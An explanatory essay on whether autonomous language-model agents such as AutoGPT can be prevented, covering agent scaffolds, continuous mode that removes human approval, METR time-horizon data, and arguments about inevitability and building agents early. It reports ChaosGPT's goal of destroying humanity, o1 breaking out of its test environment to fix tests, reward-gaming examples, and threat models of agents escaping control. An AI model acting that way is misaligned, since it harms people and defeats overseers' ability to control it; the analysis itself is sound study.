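# Can autonomous AI agents such as AutoGPT be prevented from being built?

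## What AutoGPT was and how a language model is turned into an agent

AutoGPT is an agent, a computer program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out its own actions with little human direction. A language model by itself is not an agent. It has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever passage it receives, and it stops once it has returned its continuation. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, wrote AutoGPT to keep such a model going. According to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023), he uploaded it on 30 March 2023 to GitHub, a website where programmers share software. The code was open-source, so anyone could read, copy and change it, and within weeks it was the most popular project on the site.

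People disagree about whether anyone could have prevented such agents, or still can. Some think agents will appear whatever anyone decides. Others think it is safer to build them early and in the open, while the models inside them are still weak. Some would ban highly autonomous agents outright, while others would let people build agents and use the law to govern what the agents do. Much of the disagreement comes down to the practical question of which parts make up an agent and who controls each one.

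### The parts of an agent

An agent like AutoGPT has five parts: a model, a scaffold, a memory, tools and computing power. The model generates text that includes the next action. The scaffold, which some writers call a harness, is an ordinary program that gives the model a goal, carries out the actions in that text and returns the results. The model retains nothing between requests, so the agent needs a memory outside it. Tools let the scaffold do things such as search the web, save a file or run code. The model needs a great deal of computing power, and the rest of the agent needs very little.

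| Part | What it does | Who supplied it for AutoGPT in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Takes in a prompt and returns text that proposes an action | OpenAI, which charged for each request |
| Scaffold | Builds the prompt, runs the action, stores the result | Richards and other developers, free of charge |
| Memory | Holds earlier actions and results for later prompts | Pinecone, a database service |
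| Tools | Connect the scaffold to websites, files and other programs | Authors of plug-ins and the operators of the websites |
| Computing power | Runs the model and the scaffold | OpenAI's servers for the model, the user's own machine for the scaffold |

AutoGPT used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that same month, or the older and weaker GPT-3.5 for users without access to GPT-4. Both were hosted models that ran only on OpenAI's servers, and a scaffold reached them through an API, a connection that the provider can cut off. Pinecone is a vector database, which stores each passage as a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, so the scaffold can retrieve stored passages that are close in meaning to what it is currently processing.

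OpenAI, which appears in two rows of the table, was the only supplier listed that could in principle have halted every copy of AutoGPT at once, by refusing the requests. Richards could not have recalled the scaffold once other people had copied it. OpenAI's power depended on GPT-4 having no substitute. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn that future agents might run on free models as capable as GPT-4 was then. If users can download such a model and run it at home, no supplier can stop the agent by refusing requests.

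### The loop

The scaffold is simple enough to write in a few lines. The version below is a simplified form of the general design, not Richards's own code.

```
goal   = what the user typed in
memory = empty

repeat:
    prompt = instructions + list of tools + goal + relevant memory
    reply  = model(prompt)           # text only; nothing has happened yet
    action = the command named in the reply

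    if action is "finish": stop
    if approval is switched on: ask the user, and stop on a "no"

    result = run(action)             # ordinary code does the acting
    memory = memory + action + result
```

For example, a user might want the heights of Scotland's three highest mountains saved in a file. On the first turn the memory is empty, so the prompt contains only the instructions, the tools and the goal. The model returns a line of text that names the search tool and a query. The scaffold recognises the command, sends the query to a search engine and stores the results: Ben Nevis at 1,345 metres, Ben Macdui at 1,309 and Braeriach at 1,296.

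On the second turn, the prompt contains the same goal followed by the search result. The model returns a command to write the three heights into a file, which is a sensible continuation of that text. The scaffold creates the file and records this in the memory. On the third turn, the prompt shows the goal, the search and the finished file, so the model returns the command "finish" and the loop ends. The model produced only three short pieces of text, and a conventional program acted on them by searching the internet and writing to the disk.

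If the memory lookup does not retrieve the note about the file, the third prompt will contain the goal and the list of mountains, as before, but no record that the file was written. The model will then probably propose writing it again. Users in 2023 complained that they had to watch AutoGPT in case it got stuck in such a loop.

For larger goals, AutoGPT added a list of tasks. In *On AutoGPT*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) described how the program used GPT-4 to generate, prioritize and execute tasks, adding new ones as results came in. He compared this to recursive function calls in programming, where a procedure calls itself to handle a smaller part of the problem. The agent splits a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, until it reaches something the system can do directly. The scheme therefore works only as well as the system performs these smallest steps. If the model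 can reliably complete bigger subtasks, the agent needs fewer of them and has fewer chances to go wrong.

By default, AutoGPT needed a person's approval before it acted. The instructions in *Auto GPT*, a copy of the project's code, told users to type "y" to authorise a proposed action, "y" with a number to approve that many actions in advance, or "n" to exit. They could also type comments for the model. Adding one word to the command line switched on "continuous mode", which removed the approval step. In AutoGPT's user guide, the developers advised against using this mode: "It is potentially dangerous and may cause your AI to run forever". They added that the program might do things its user would not normally authorise, and that anyone who switched the mode on did so at their own risk. They published the feature despite these warnings, so the decision to use it lay with whoever downloaded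 the code.

An agent that kept running also kept adding to the user's bill. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than an English word. An agent uses far more tokens than a person typing questions, because the scaffold has to send the goal, the instructions and the relevant memory again at every step. If an agent takes 50 steps of 8,000 tokens each, at an assumed flat price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, it uses 400,000 tokens and costs $12, or 24 cents a step. At the same rate, an agent left in continuous mode overnight, taking one step a minute for eight hours, would cost about $115, whether or not it had achieved anything. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk of the new programs, though he could easily imagine versions that would be hard to control.

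### Spring 2023

Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle-based partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, built a similar program. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" that drafted their business ideas and marketing copy, and he wondered whether GPT-4 could run the entire company. He made a prototype and posted about it on Twitter. A friend called it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can, though the program was far less capable than that. Nakajima told Kahn that he realized only then that his program would work better as a general agent for carrying out tasks than as the founder of a company.

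Nakajima, who created BabyAGI, was an investor and not a software developer by trade, and according to Mowshowitz he had GPT-4 write the code for him. The model that the scaffold was for could therefore already supply the skill needed to build it. Nakajima's original version planned and ranked tasks but did not act on its answers in the world. Other developers soon published versions that did, among them a team from LangChain, which makes an open-source tool for linking prompts together. Once the code is public, a designer who left out the ability to act cannot stop others from adding it.

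By mid-April there were many such programs, and people had begun to call the whole category "AutoGPT". An agent framework is a scaffold that its makers publish for others to install, reuse and extend; OpenClaw is a well-known later example. Researchers at Stanford and Google separately developed a similar design. They filled a small simulated town with 25 characters and wrapped a language model in code that gave each one an identity, a memory and a plan for the day, and had it reflect on what it had observed. The characters talked and acted on their plans over several simulated days. As far as Mowshowitz could tell, the researchers had not given them an economy to compete in or long-term goals.

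Within weeks of the tools becoming available, somebody also made ChaosGPT, an agent with explicit instructions to cause mayhem, sow distrust and destroy the human race. Nothing came of it. But people debating AI risk had often asked why a machine would ever pursue such a goal, and ChaosGPT showed that a person might simply give it one. A loop of the kind shown above will accept any goal, so any check on the goal has to come from the model, its provider or the user.

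The agents achieved much less than the excitement about them suggested. Enthusiasts posted videos of agents prospecting for customers, and others described using them to research products, prepare for podcasts, and write and debug software. Mowshowitz looked for accomplishments and found almost none. AutoGPT got distracted or confused and left tasks half-finished. The favourable reports, mostly about market research, described work that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could more or less do already, though the scaffold saved the user some prompting. Many people were showing off the tool, and he was struck by how few were showing results. These are one observer's impressions from the first weeks, not a measurement, but Mowshowitz expected agents to become powerful and had no reason to play down their successes.

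He also predicted that, with so many people tinkering, it would soon become clear which tasks were hard for the underlying model and which had only lacked the right scaffolding.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Writers disagreed about whether a program this unreliable counted as an agent. Sarah Constantin, a writer whose argument Mowshowitz discusses, thought it did not, at least in the sense that should worry people. In her view, a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world to predict the effects of its actions, and it would need to keep its goal even as its way of describing the world changed. She thought AI was nowhere near either, and did not expect such a system in the 2020s. Mowshowitz doubted that these abilities were so mysterious. He thought that years of tinkering with scaffolds would probably make agents as persistent in their goals as humans are, and that a model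 that represented the world well enough would learn causality in the process.

Their exchange treats agency as something a system has or lacks. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw that line. They named four characteristics, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, and which together tend to make it more of an agent:

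- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long period.

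Their example is a literature review. A person using a search engine types the queries, opens the papers, follows up references and writes the text. A more agentic system would take the topic and do the searching itself, and the user would no longer choose, or be able to choose, which papers counted as relevant. The task is the same in both cases, but the person hands over more of it to the more agentic system.

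AutoGPT rated higher on some of these scales than on others. It needed only a goal, which made it highly underspecified, and its scaffold repeated that goal to the model at every step. Its directness of impact was low when the user approved each action, higher when the user approved twenty at a time, and highest in continuous mode. A hobbyist could supply all of this in an afternoon, but not long-term planning, because the quality of a plan depended on GPT-4. The agent kept failing at long-term planning.

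Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, which in their scheme is closest to directness of impact. Many factory robots work for long periods without an operator, but they perform fixed movements with fixed results, so they are autonomous without being agents. The distinction is useful for drafting a prohibition, because a rule against systems that act without human approval would cover the robot but not an AutoGPT whose user approves actions by pressing "y" without reading them. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent takes no responsibility away from the people who build and run it.

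### How far agents have come

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. Its unit is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then joins a model to a scaffold that provides tools and manages the loop, which is AutoGPT's arrangement in more careful hands, and runs the resulting agent six times on each task. A curve fitted to the outcomes gives the chance of success for each length of task. In its usual form the curve is

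p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human working time, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the formula gives one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

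*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, the areas where AutoGPT had failed. By early 2026 the existing tasks were becoming too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, but the margin of error on the second figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

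METR therefore built a harder set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months. The best public models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, and running the older trend backwards from there gives a rough estimate of five to six minutes for March 2023, when AutoGPT started.

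The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

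Agents do worse when no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its staff could use, and the staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models were "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

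*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the benchmark trend, comparing it with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI work inside their own companies. The comparison uses the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50 per cent. On real work, that length was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates in line with METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Those estimates are partly reconstructed from models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution. But the direction of the gap fits METR's own long-standing caveats. Its tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and they suit a newcomer with no knowledge of the project, whereas most jobs involve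 other people, unwritten background knowledge, and results that no algorithm can score.

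## The argument that agents will be built whatever anyone decides

Many people who watched AutoGPT spread concluded that nobody could have stopped it and that nobody will stop its successors. Their argument has four premises:

- Capable language models are available to anyone who can pay for them or download them.
- Turning a model into an agent takes little money or skill.
- Many people have a reason to do it.
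- No company or government can refuse all of them.

If all four hold, somebody will build agents even if most developers and countries decide against it. What happened in spring 2023 is good evidence for the first two, since Nakajima could use GPT-4 and have it write his scaffold.

The claim that nobody can refuse everyone has weaker support, because nobody was refusing in spring 2023. OpenAI kept answering AutoGPT's requests, so the episode shows how people behave when the supplier lets them, but not what would have happened if OpenAI had cut them off. Mowshowitz thought the claim was obvious. He wrote that the best plan would be to have AIs that are not agents, but that this fails once people deliberately wrap code around them to make them agents, and "we've checked with actual humans about the possibility of kindly not doing that". He also expected well-meaning users to give agents dangerous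 goals by accident, such as getting them coffee at eight every morning no matter what. He therefore argued for building agents early, to avoid an agent overhang, a stock of model capability that someone could suddenly put to use in agents.

### Why agents might replace tools

The obvious alternative to an agent is tool AI, which answers questions or makes predictions and leaves all action to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, promoted the idea from 2011, with Google Maps as his example. He described tools and agents as both calculating which action would best serve some aim. A tool then displays the answer, while an agent carries it out. This reassured him because programmers could separate the two steps and leave out the dangerous one. AutoGPT depended on the same separation, but Richards added the step of carrying out the action, which Karnofsky wanted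 to leave out.

The best-known case against relying on tool AIs is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. He argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are worth more money and will be more intelligent. Most of his examples predate ChatGPT.

The argument about money relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If an AI speeds up a fraction f of a job by a factor of k, the whole job becomes faster by

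S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

S can never exceed 1/(1 − f), however large k becomes. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading program's decisions take, so a better program can at most double the speed. Similarly, a report might need nine hours of writing and one hour of checking by a manager. An AI that writes 90 times faster cuts the writing to six minutes, but the whole job still takes 66 minutes, which is about nine times faster than before. Without the manager, it takes six minutes, which is 100 times faster. The benefit of removing the person grows as the AI improves, and an owner may accept a less accurate AI to get it.

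Gwern adds that people become worse at checking as they do less of the work. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and the players' role later shrank largely to preparing openings. Chess suits Gwern's argument, though, because losing a game does little harm and everyone can see who won. Amdahl's law also measures only time. If the manager catches one error in a hundred reports and that error would have led to a lawsuit against the firm, the hour of checking may be worthwhile. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

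His argument about intelligence is more surprising. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough data to learn when action helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. It can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off point on a line to within one part in a thousand. It needs about a thousand labelled points if they are chosen at random. If it can choose which points to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time and finish after ten questions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which took it to the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that had never occurred in human games.

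However, Gwern uses a very broad notion of action, which includes a network deciding which part of a picture to examine or how long to go on computing. Such a system would score close to zero on Chan and colleagues' scale of directness of impact, because it changes nothing outside the computer. So the argument about intelligence gives developers a reason to train their models by the methods used for agents, and to let the models search and experiment. It gives them much less reason to let the models send emails or move money without approval, and Gwern has to rely on the argument about money to support that step.

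### Five pressures towards agency

Chan and colleagues made a similar forecast but cited a wider set of causes: economic gain, military advantage, scientific curiosity and prestige, a lack of regulation, and agency that emerges without anyone designing it.

On economic gain, they add to Gwern's point about labour that a system given only a goal can search among solutions that a person would never have specified. They cite the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games against the champion Lee Sedol, which confused spectators.

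The military pressure comes from rivalry. If commanders believe that human decision-making slows them down, one country's more agentic system may push others to build their own. Chan and colleagues note that Britain's defence AI strategy mentioned "geostrategic competition" but set up no oversight specifically for increasingly agentic systems. They thought a total ban would be hard to introduce and maintain, but that states might find it easier to restrict such systems to a small group of technologically advanced users. This position is much less fatalistic than Mowshowitz's.

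One part of this argument is that building agents brings prestige, and the evidence includes statements by two pioneers of AI research. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Richard Sutton called the creation of beings far more intelligent than humans "a great and glorious goal". A company that builds such systems also finds it easier to hire good scientists, and a government can present the systems as a sign of national strength.

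In early 2023, neither the draft EU AI Act, which sorted systems by the data they used and the setting they worked in, nor Britain's sector-by-sector regulation dealt with the development of agents. This lack of regulation is an odd reason to think agents will be built whatever anyone decides, because legislators can change it.

Emergent agency would be the hardest of the five to prevent by law. People with goals and plans wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so a model can imitate such people without any further design. Researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved models' multi-step reasoning. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or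 not anyone wants that. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If this is right, a company that wanted to sell only tools could not be sure that its AIs would be tools. But o1 could do this only because its testers had connected it to a computer, and a model with the same tendencies but no scaffold would only have described the plan.

Chan and colleagues said only that these factors together raised their estimate of how likely more agentic systems are. They answered the objection that unreliable agents would put buyers off by saying that hype and investment outweighed this barrier. They expected companies to overcome the limitations or ignore them.

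### The arithmetic of many builders

If each of n people has a probability p of building an agent, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them does it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one does is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 per cent, the result depends almost entirely on the number of people:

| Possible builders | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% |
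| 69 | 50% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

Persuading people not to build agents does little when many people could build one. If a campaign cut each of the thousand people's probability of building an agent from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them built one would still be 63 per cent. To bring that chance below 10 per cent, each person's probability would have to fall to about one in 9,500.

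The calculation assumes that the builders' decisions and failures are unrelated, but in 2023 AutoGPT's users all depended on OpenAI. Suppose a single supplier is equally likely to serve everyone or refuse everyone, and that each of a thousand people has a 2 per cent chance of building an agent if it serves them. Each person's chance is still 1 per cent, as in the table. But the chance that somebody builds one is now 50 per cent, and a million more hobbyists would not raise it, because they would all depend on the same supplier. That limit rises when a second supplier appears, and it disappears when people can download a good enough model.

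Copying also violates the assumption, but in the opposite direction. Most people who ran AutoGPT in April 2023 downloaded Richards's code rather than building an agent themselves, so one person's decision made an agent available to everybody else.

The formula treats p as a given number. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain how it could be well above zero even if every builder means well. Suppose that some initiative has a true value V to the world, and that V is negative. Each person estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If F(x) is the probability that the error is below x, each person wrongly goes ahead with probability

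p = 1 − F(−V)

In the paper's example, V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one person does so is about half in a group of four and 97 per cent in a group of twenty. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be further from the truth in a larger group.

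Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should hold back more than they would on their own judgement. They could pool their information, take a vote, or act only when the apparent benefit exceeds a higher threshold. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. These remedies suit a few governments or laboratories better than GitHub users, who don't know how many of them there are and cannot hold a vote. The remedies also assume that people care about the common good, and whoever made ChaosGPT may not have.

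Bostrom and colleagues concede that if everyone had followed this advice in the past, the results might not have been better, since dissenters acting alone have brought about a good deal of progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, builds on that concession to defend acting alone. For agents, the formula gives only the probability that somebody will build them, and whether that is good depends on the sign of V. If building them early makes the world safer, as Mowshowitz believes, it is good that a crowd of hobbyists will almost certainly do it.

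### Demand and curiosity

Companies have a commercial motive to build agents, and one that held back in the 2026 market would quickly be at a disadvantage. Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, had more than five million weekly users by June, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth of them were knowledge workers who were not developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent mode for office tasks. Within days the two products together had passed eight million weekly users, according to Dong's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍* (2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. When OpenAI announced that it had reached seven million, its rival Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised the usage limits on its own coding agent by half within hours.

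People are also giving agents bigger pieces of work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than a tenth of Codex users run three or more agents at once in a given week. In the first half of the year, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors wrote the study, which covers OpenAI's own product. They found that adoption was lower and more uneven outside the company than inside it.

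*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported from the company's filing for a stock market listing that it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported another $17 billion for the following three months, though growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss. Not all of this revenue comes from agents. Anthropic wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators that handle assignments lasting weeks. In the filing, it also warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with agents, which is Gwern's argument about bottlenecks.

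It is less clear that buyers are profiting. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports a McKinsey survey of organisations around the world, found that the share of large organisations expanding their use of agents had risen from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, but that the share of smaller ones had stayed at 22 per cent. The share of all respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit had also stayed at about 37 per cent. So companies are adopting agents before the financial results that Gwern's argument predicts have appeared in their accounts. This is consistent with his claim about pressure, but it would also fit a boom that later disappoints.

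People also build agents out of curiosity, even when they have no customers. Richards gave AutoGPT away, and nobody stood to earn anything from ChaosGPT. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that two OpenAI researchers boasted in July 2025 that their latest agent had helped to train a better version of itself. One of them wrote cheerfully that they were working hard to automate their own job. The evidence for this motive consists of anecdotes and quotations, and employees of a company that sells agents may be motivated by both curiosity and profit.

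The two motives, curiosity and profit, respond to different restraints. A company may drop a product if liability or insurance makes it unprofitable, but that would have little effect on a hobbyist who has no product. A hobbyist can build the scaffold out of curiosity but cannot pay to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, which requires investors who expect a return. If commercial demand disappeared, people would still build agents, but only around existing models.

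### Technological determinism

Critics of this kind of forecast call it technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and society has to adapt. Chan and colleagues discuss two parts of this objection. First, if the progress of AI looks inevitable, its builders no longer seem accountable, and regulating or stopping them seems pointless. Second, the forecast neglects the social and cultural structures that shape what people build and whom it harms.

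They accept that these dangers are real, but answer that a person can campaign to ban particular kinds of agent while also studying how to reduce the harm if the campaign fails, as long as they are careful about how they present the work. This is a good defence of their research, which is justified as long as agents might spread. It does not support the claim that agents will be built whatever anyone decides.

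One weakness of that stronger claim is that people who believe it may make it true. A developer who would prefer that nobody built a certain agent may build it anyway because they expect a competitor to. If a thousand developers reason like this and each one's probability of building it rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of them does so rises from 63 per cent to near certainty. Developers might also become less likely to build it if they had good reason to trust one another's restraint. Several of the premises also describe decisions. OpenAI chose to sell hobbyists access to GPT-4, and legislators chose which systems to regulate. Finding out whether societies have ever sustained such decisions about a technology that many people wanted requires historical evidence, which the formula does not provide.

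The argument also leaves open when an agent will be built. Even if somebody is bound to build it eventually, it may matter a great deal whether that happens this year or in ten years, and whether a careful company or a careless one builds it first.

### Software that never became an agent

Another reply to Gwern is that most useful software has stayed passive. A spreadsheet does nothing until somebody opens it, and no self-directed version has replaced it. Automated trading programs do act by themselves, but their owners keep them within narrow limits because a program with too much freedom might lose money or break the law. Gwern's reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern summarises as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

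The spreadsheet is now a less convincing example than it was. It is still passive, but agents can take over the work people do with a program without the program itself becoming an agent. OpenAI lists spreadsheets, reports, presentations and contracts among the main things that knowledge workers make with Codex.

The point about narrow limits has held up better. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys of businesses that use autonomous agents. In July, 75 per cent of them let agents make some changes to live systems with automated checks but no human review, or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56 per cent. Two surveys a month apart are thin evidence of a trend, and 56 per cent is still a majority. But these businesses were still investing in tools to evaluate agents when the figure fell, so a company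 can want agents and still want a manager to oversee them. There is strong market evidence that people will build and buy agents, but much weaker evidence that they will all want fully autonomous ones.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak questions how much of an agent's ability comes from the agent itself. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares a language model to a forklift, which supplies strength but goes nowhere without a driver. The model solves problems for whoever directs it, whether a person or another AI. When he wrote, developers spent nearly all their computing power training models to predict text, and only a tiny fraction on the later training that made them follow instructions. Developers have since put much more into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, so the distinction between forklift and driver is now less sharp.

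Barak does not deny that people will build agents. If anything, his account supports the premise that agents are easy to build, because the hard part, the model, already exists and only needs something to direct it. His account also suggests that even if people built only tools, they would keep improving the planning ability that a later agent could use. He disagrees with the pessimists about the consequences. If most of an agent's intelligence comes from a model that many others can use too, he expects many agents of comparable strength, with none holding a decisive lead.

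### From an agent to a catastrophic one

The argument is most convincing as a case that someone will build an agent, which several people did within weeks of GPT-4's release. People who cite it in debates about AI risk often want a much stronger conclusion, that someone will build an agent capable of causing mass death or escaping human control. Because that is a different event, its n and p have to be estimated separately.

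ChaosGPT was given the goal of destroying humanity, but its model could not carry out a long plan. A catastrophic agent would need a far more capable model, as well as a harmful goal or a serious malfunction. It would also need enough access and computing power to do damage, and it would have to get past the people and machines trying to stop it. In Barak's picture, defenders could use the same models as the attacker. That would help them less if one party had a much better model than everyone else, or if the attack were easier to carry out than to block.

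Each condition reduces either the number of people who could build such an agent or the chance that any one of them will. If 100,000 people run agents and each has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 1 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, and it would change with every new model. Even if somebody is certain to build an agent, the chance of disaster could be very small or very large.

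A small number of builders does not guarantee safety either. If only five companies can make a sufficiently capable model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic mistake, the chance that at least one makes such a mistake is 4.9 per cent, as the table shows. If they run that risk every year, it grows to about 39 per cent over a decade. The number of builders also rises if one of the companies publishes its model for anyone to download.

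## The argument for building agents early and in the open

Mowshowitz argued that if somebody is going to build agents anyway, it is better to build them as soon as possible. *On AutoGPT* starts from the failure of Plan A, which was to keep AIs from being agents at all. Models will keep improving even if nobody turns them into agents. The unused ability would then build up into an agent overhang, and whoever eventually wrote a scaffold for a much stronger model would release all of it at once. Under Plan B, people turn each model into an agent as it appears, so each new agent is only a little more capable than the last. The early ones fail while they are too weak to do much damage. Their failures act as "fire alarms", giving people several chances to correct their mistakes before an agent could do something irreversible.

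A rough formula shows how large the overhang could become. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every d months, a delay of m months makes the first agents more capable by a factor of

2^(m/d)

Over a two-year delay, the length of tasks AI agents can complete would grow about 11-fold at METR's older doubling time of seven months, or about 100-fold at its newer one of 3.6 months.

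The same formula counts against Mowshowitz's argument if people are slow to correct their mistakes. If fixing the weaknesses revealed by a failure takes six months, agents will by then complete tasks 1.8 times as long at the slower rate, and 3.2 times as long at the faster one. Building early helps only if people can fix the weaknesses before more capable models make those fixes inadequate.

Mowshowitz proposed testing agents rather than waiting for accidents. His test would put an agent in an online game with a goal, such as collecting as much gold as possible, that is best achieved by taking over the game world, and watch whether it tries. He admitted that this would not be entirely safe with a very capable agent, which could influence the real world through the human players it talked to. He also asked people to name in advance the result that would alarm them. Without such a commitment,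 people can easily dismiss each new result as not the one that matters. One candidate came from the software entrepreneur Amjad Masad, who suggested that the ultimate test of an agent was whether it could make money.

### Agents that plan in English

Seth Herd, who had spent about two decades building computer models of human thought, was much more frightened by AutoGPT but also found something hopeful in it. He wrote *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* within weeks of its release. Such an agent receives its goal and writes out its reasoning in English, so a person can read what it is trying to do. Herd thought this might make parts of alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, a lot easier than most researchers had believed. People would still have to decide which goal to give the agent. Herd had seen someone propose "reducing suffering",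 and a reader pointed out that an agent could achieve this by painlessly reducing the human population to zero. An agent could also misread a good goal, or lose track of it while pursuing subgoals.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed the idea in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They compared agents like AutoGPT with programs that learn a task by reinforcement learning, and argued that language agents largely avoid three of its faults:

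- The reward may not capture the goal. Researchers who wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A person can tell a language agent in English to stack the bricks, and its model has enough common sense to know that flipping one is not stacking.
- The program may learn a different goal that happened to fit its training. One program learned to open chests where keys were scarce, and when researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys for their own sake. A language agent can work out that spare keys open nothing.
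- Nobody may be able to tell why a neural network acted as it did. A language agent keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in a file that people can read.

They then estimated what this was worth, starting from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk that people permanently lose control of AI if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold.

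| Condition | Carlsmith | With a large reduction | With a modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that rarely seeks power is much harder to build than AGI that often does | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
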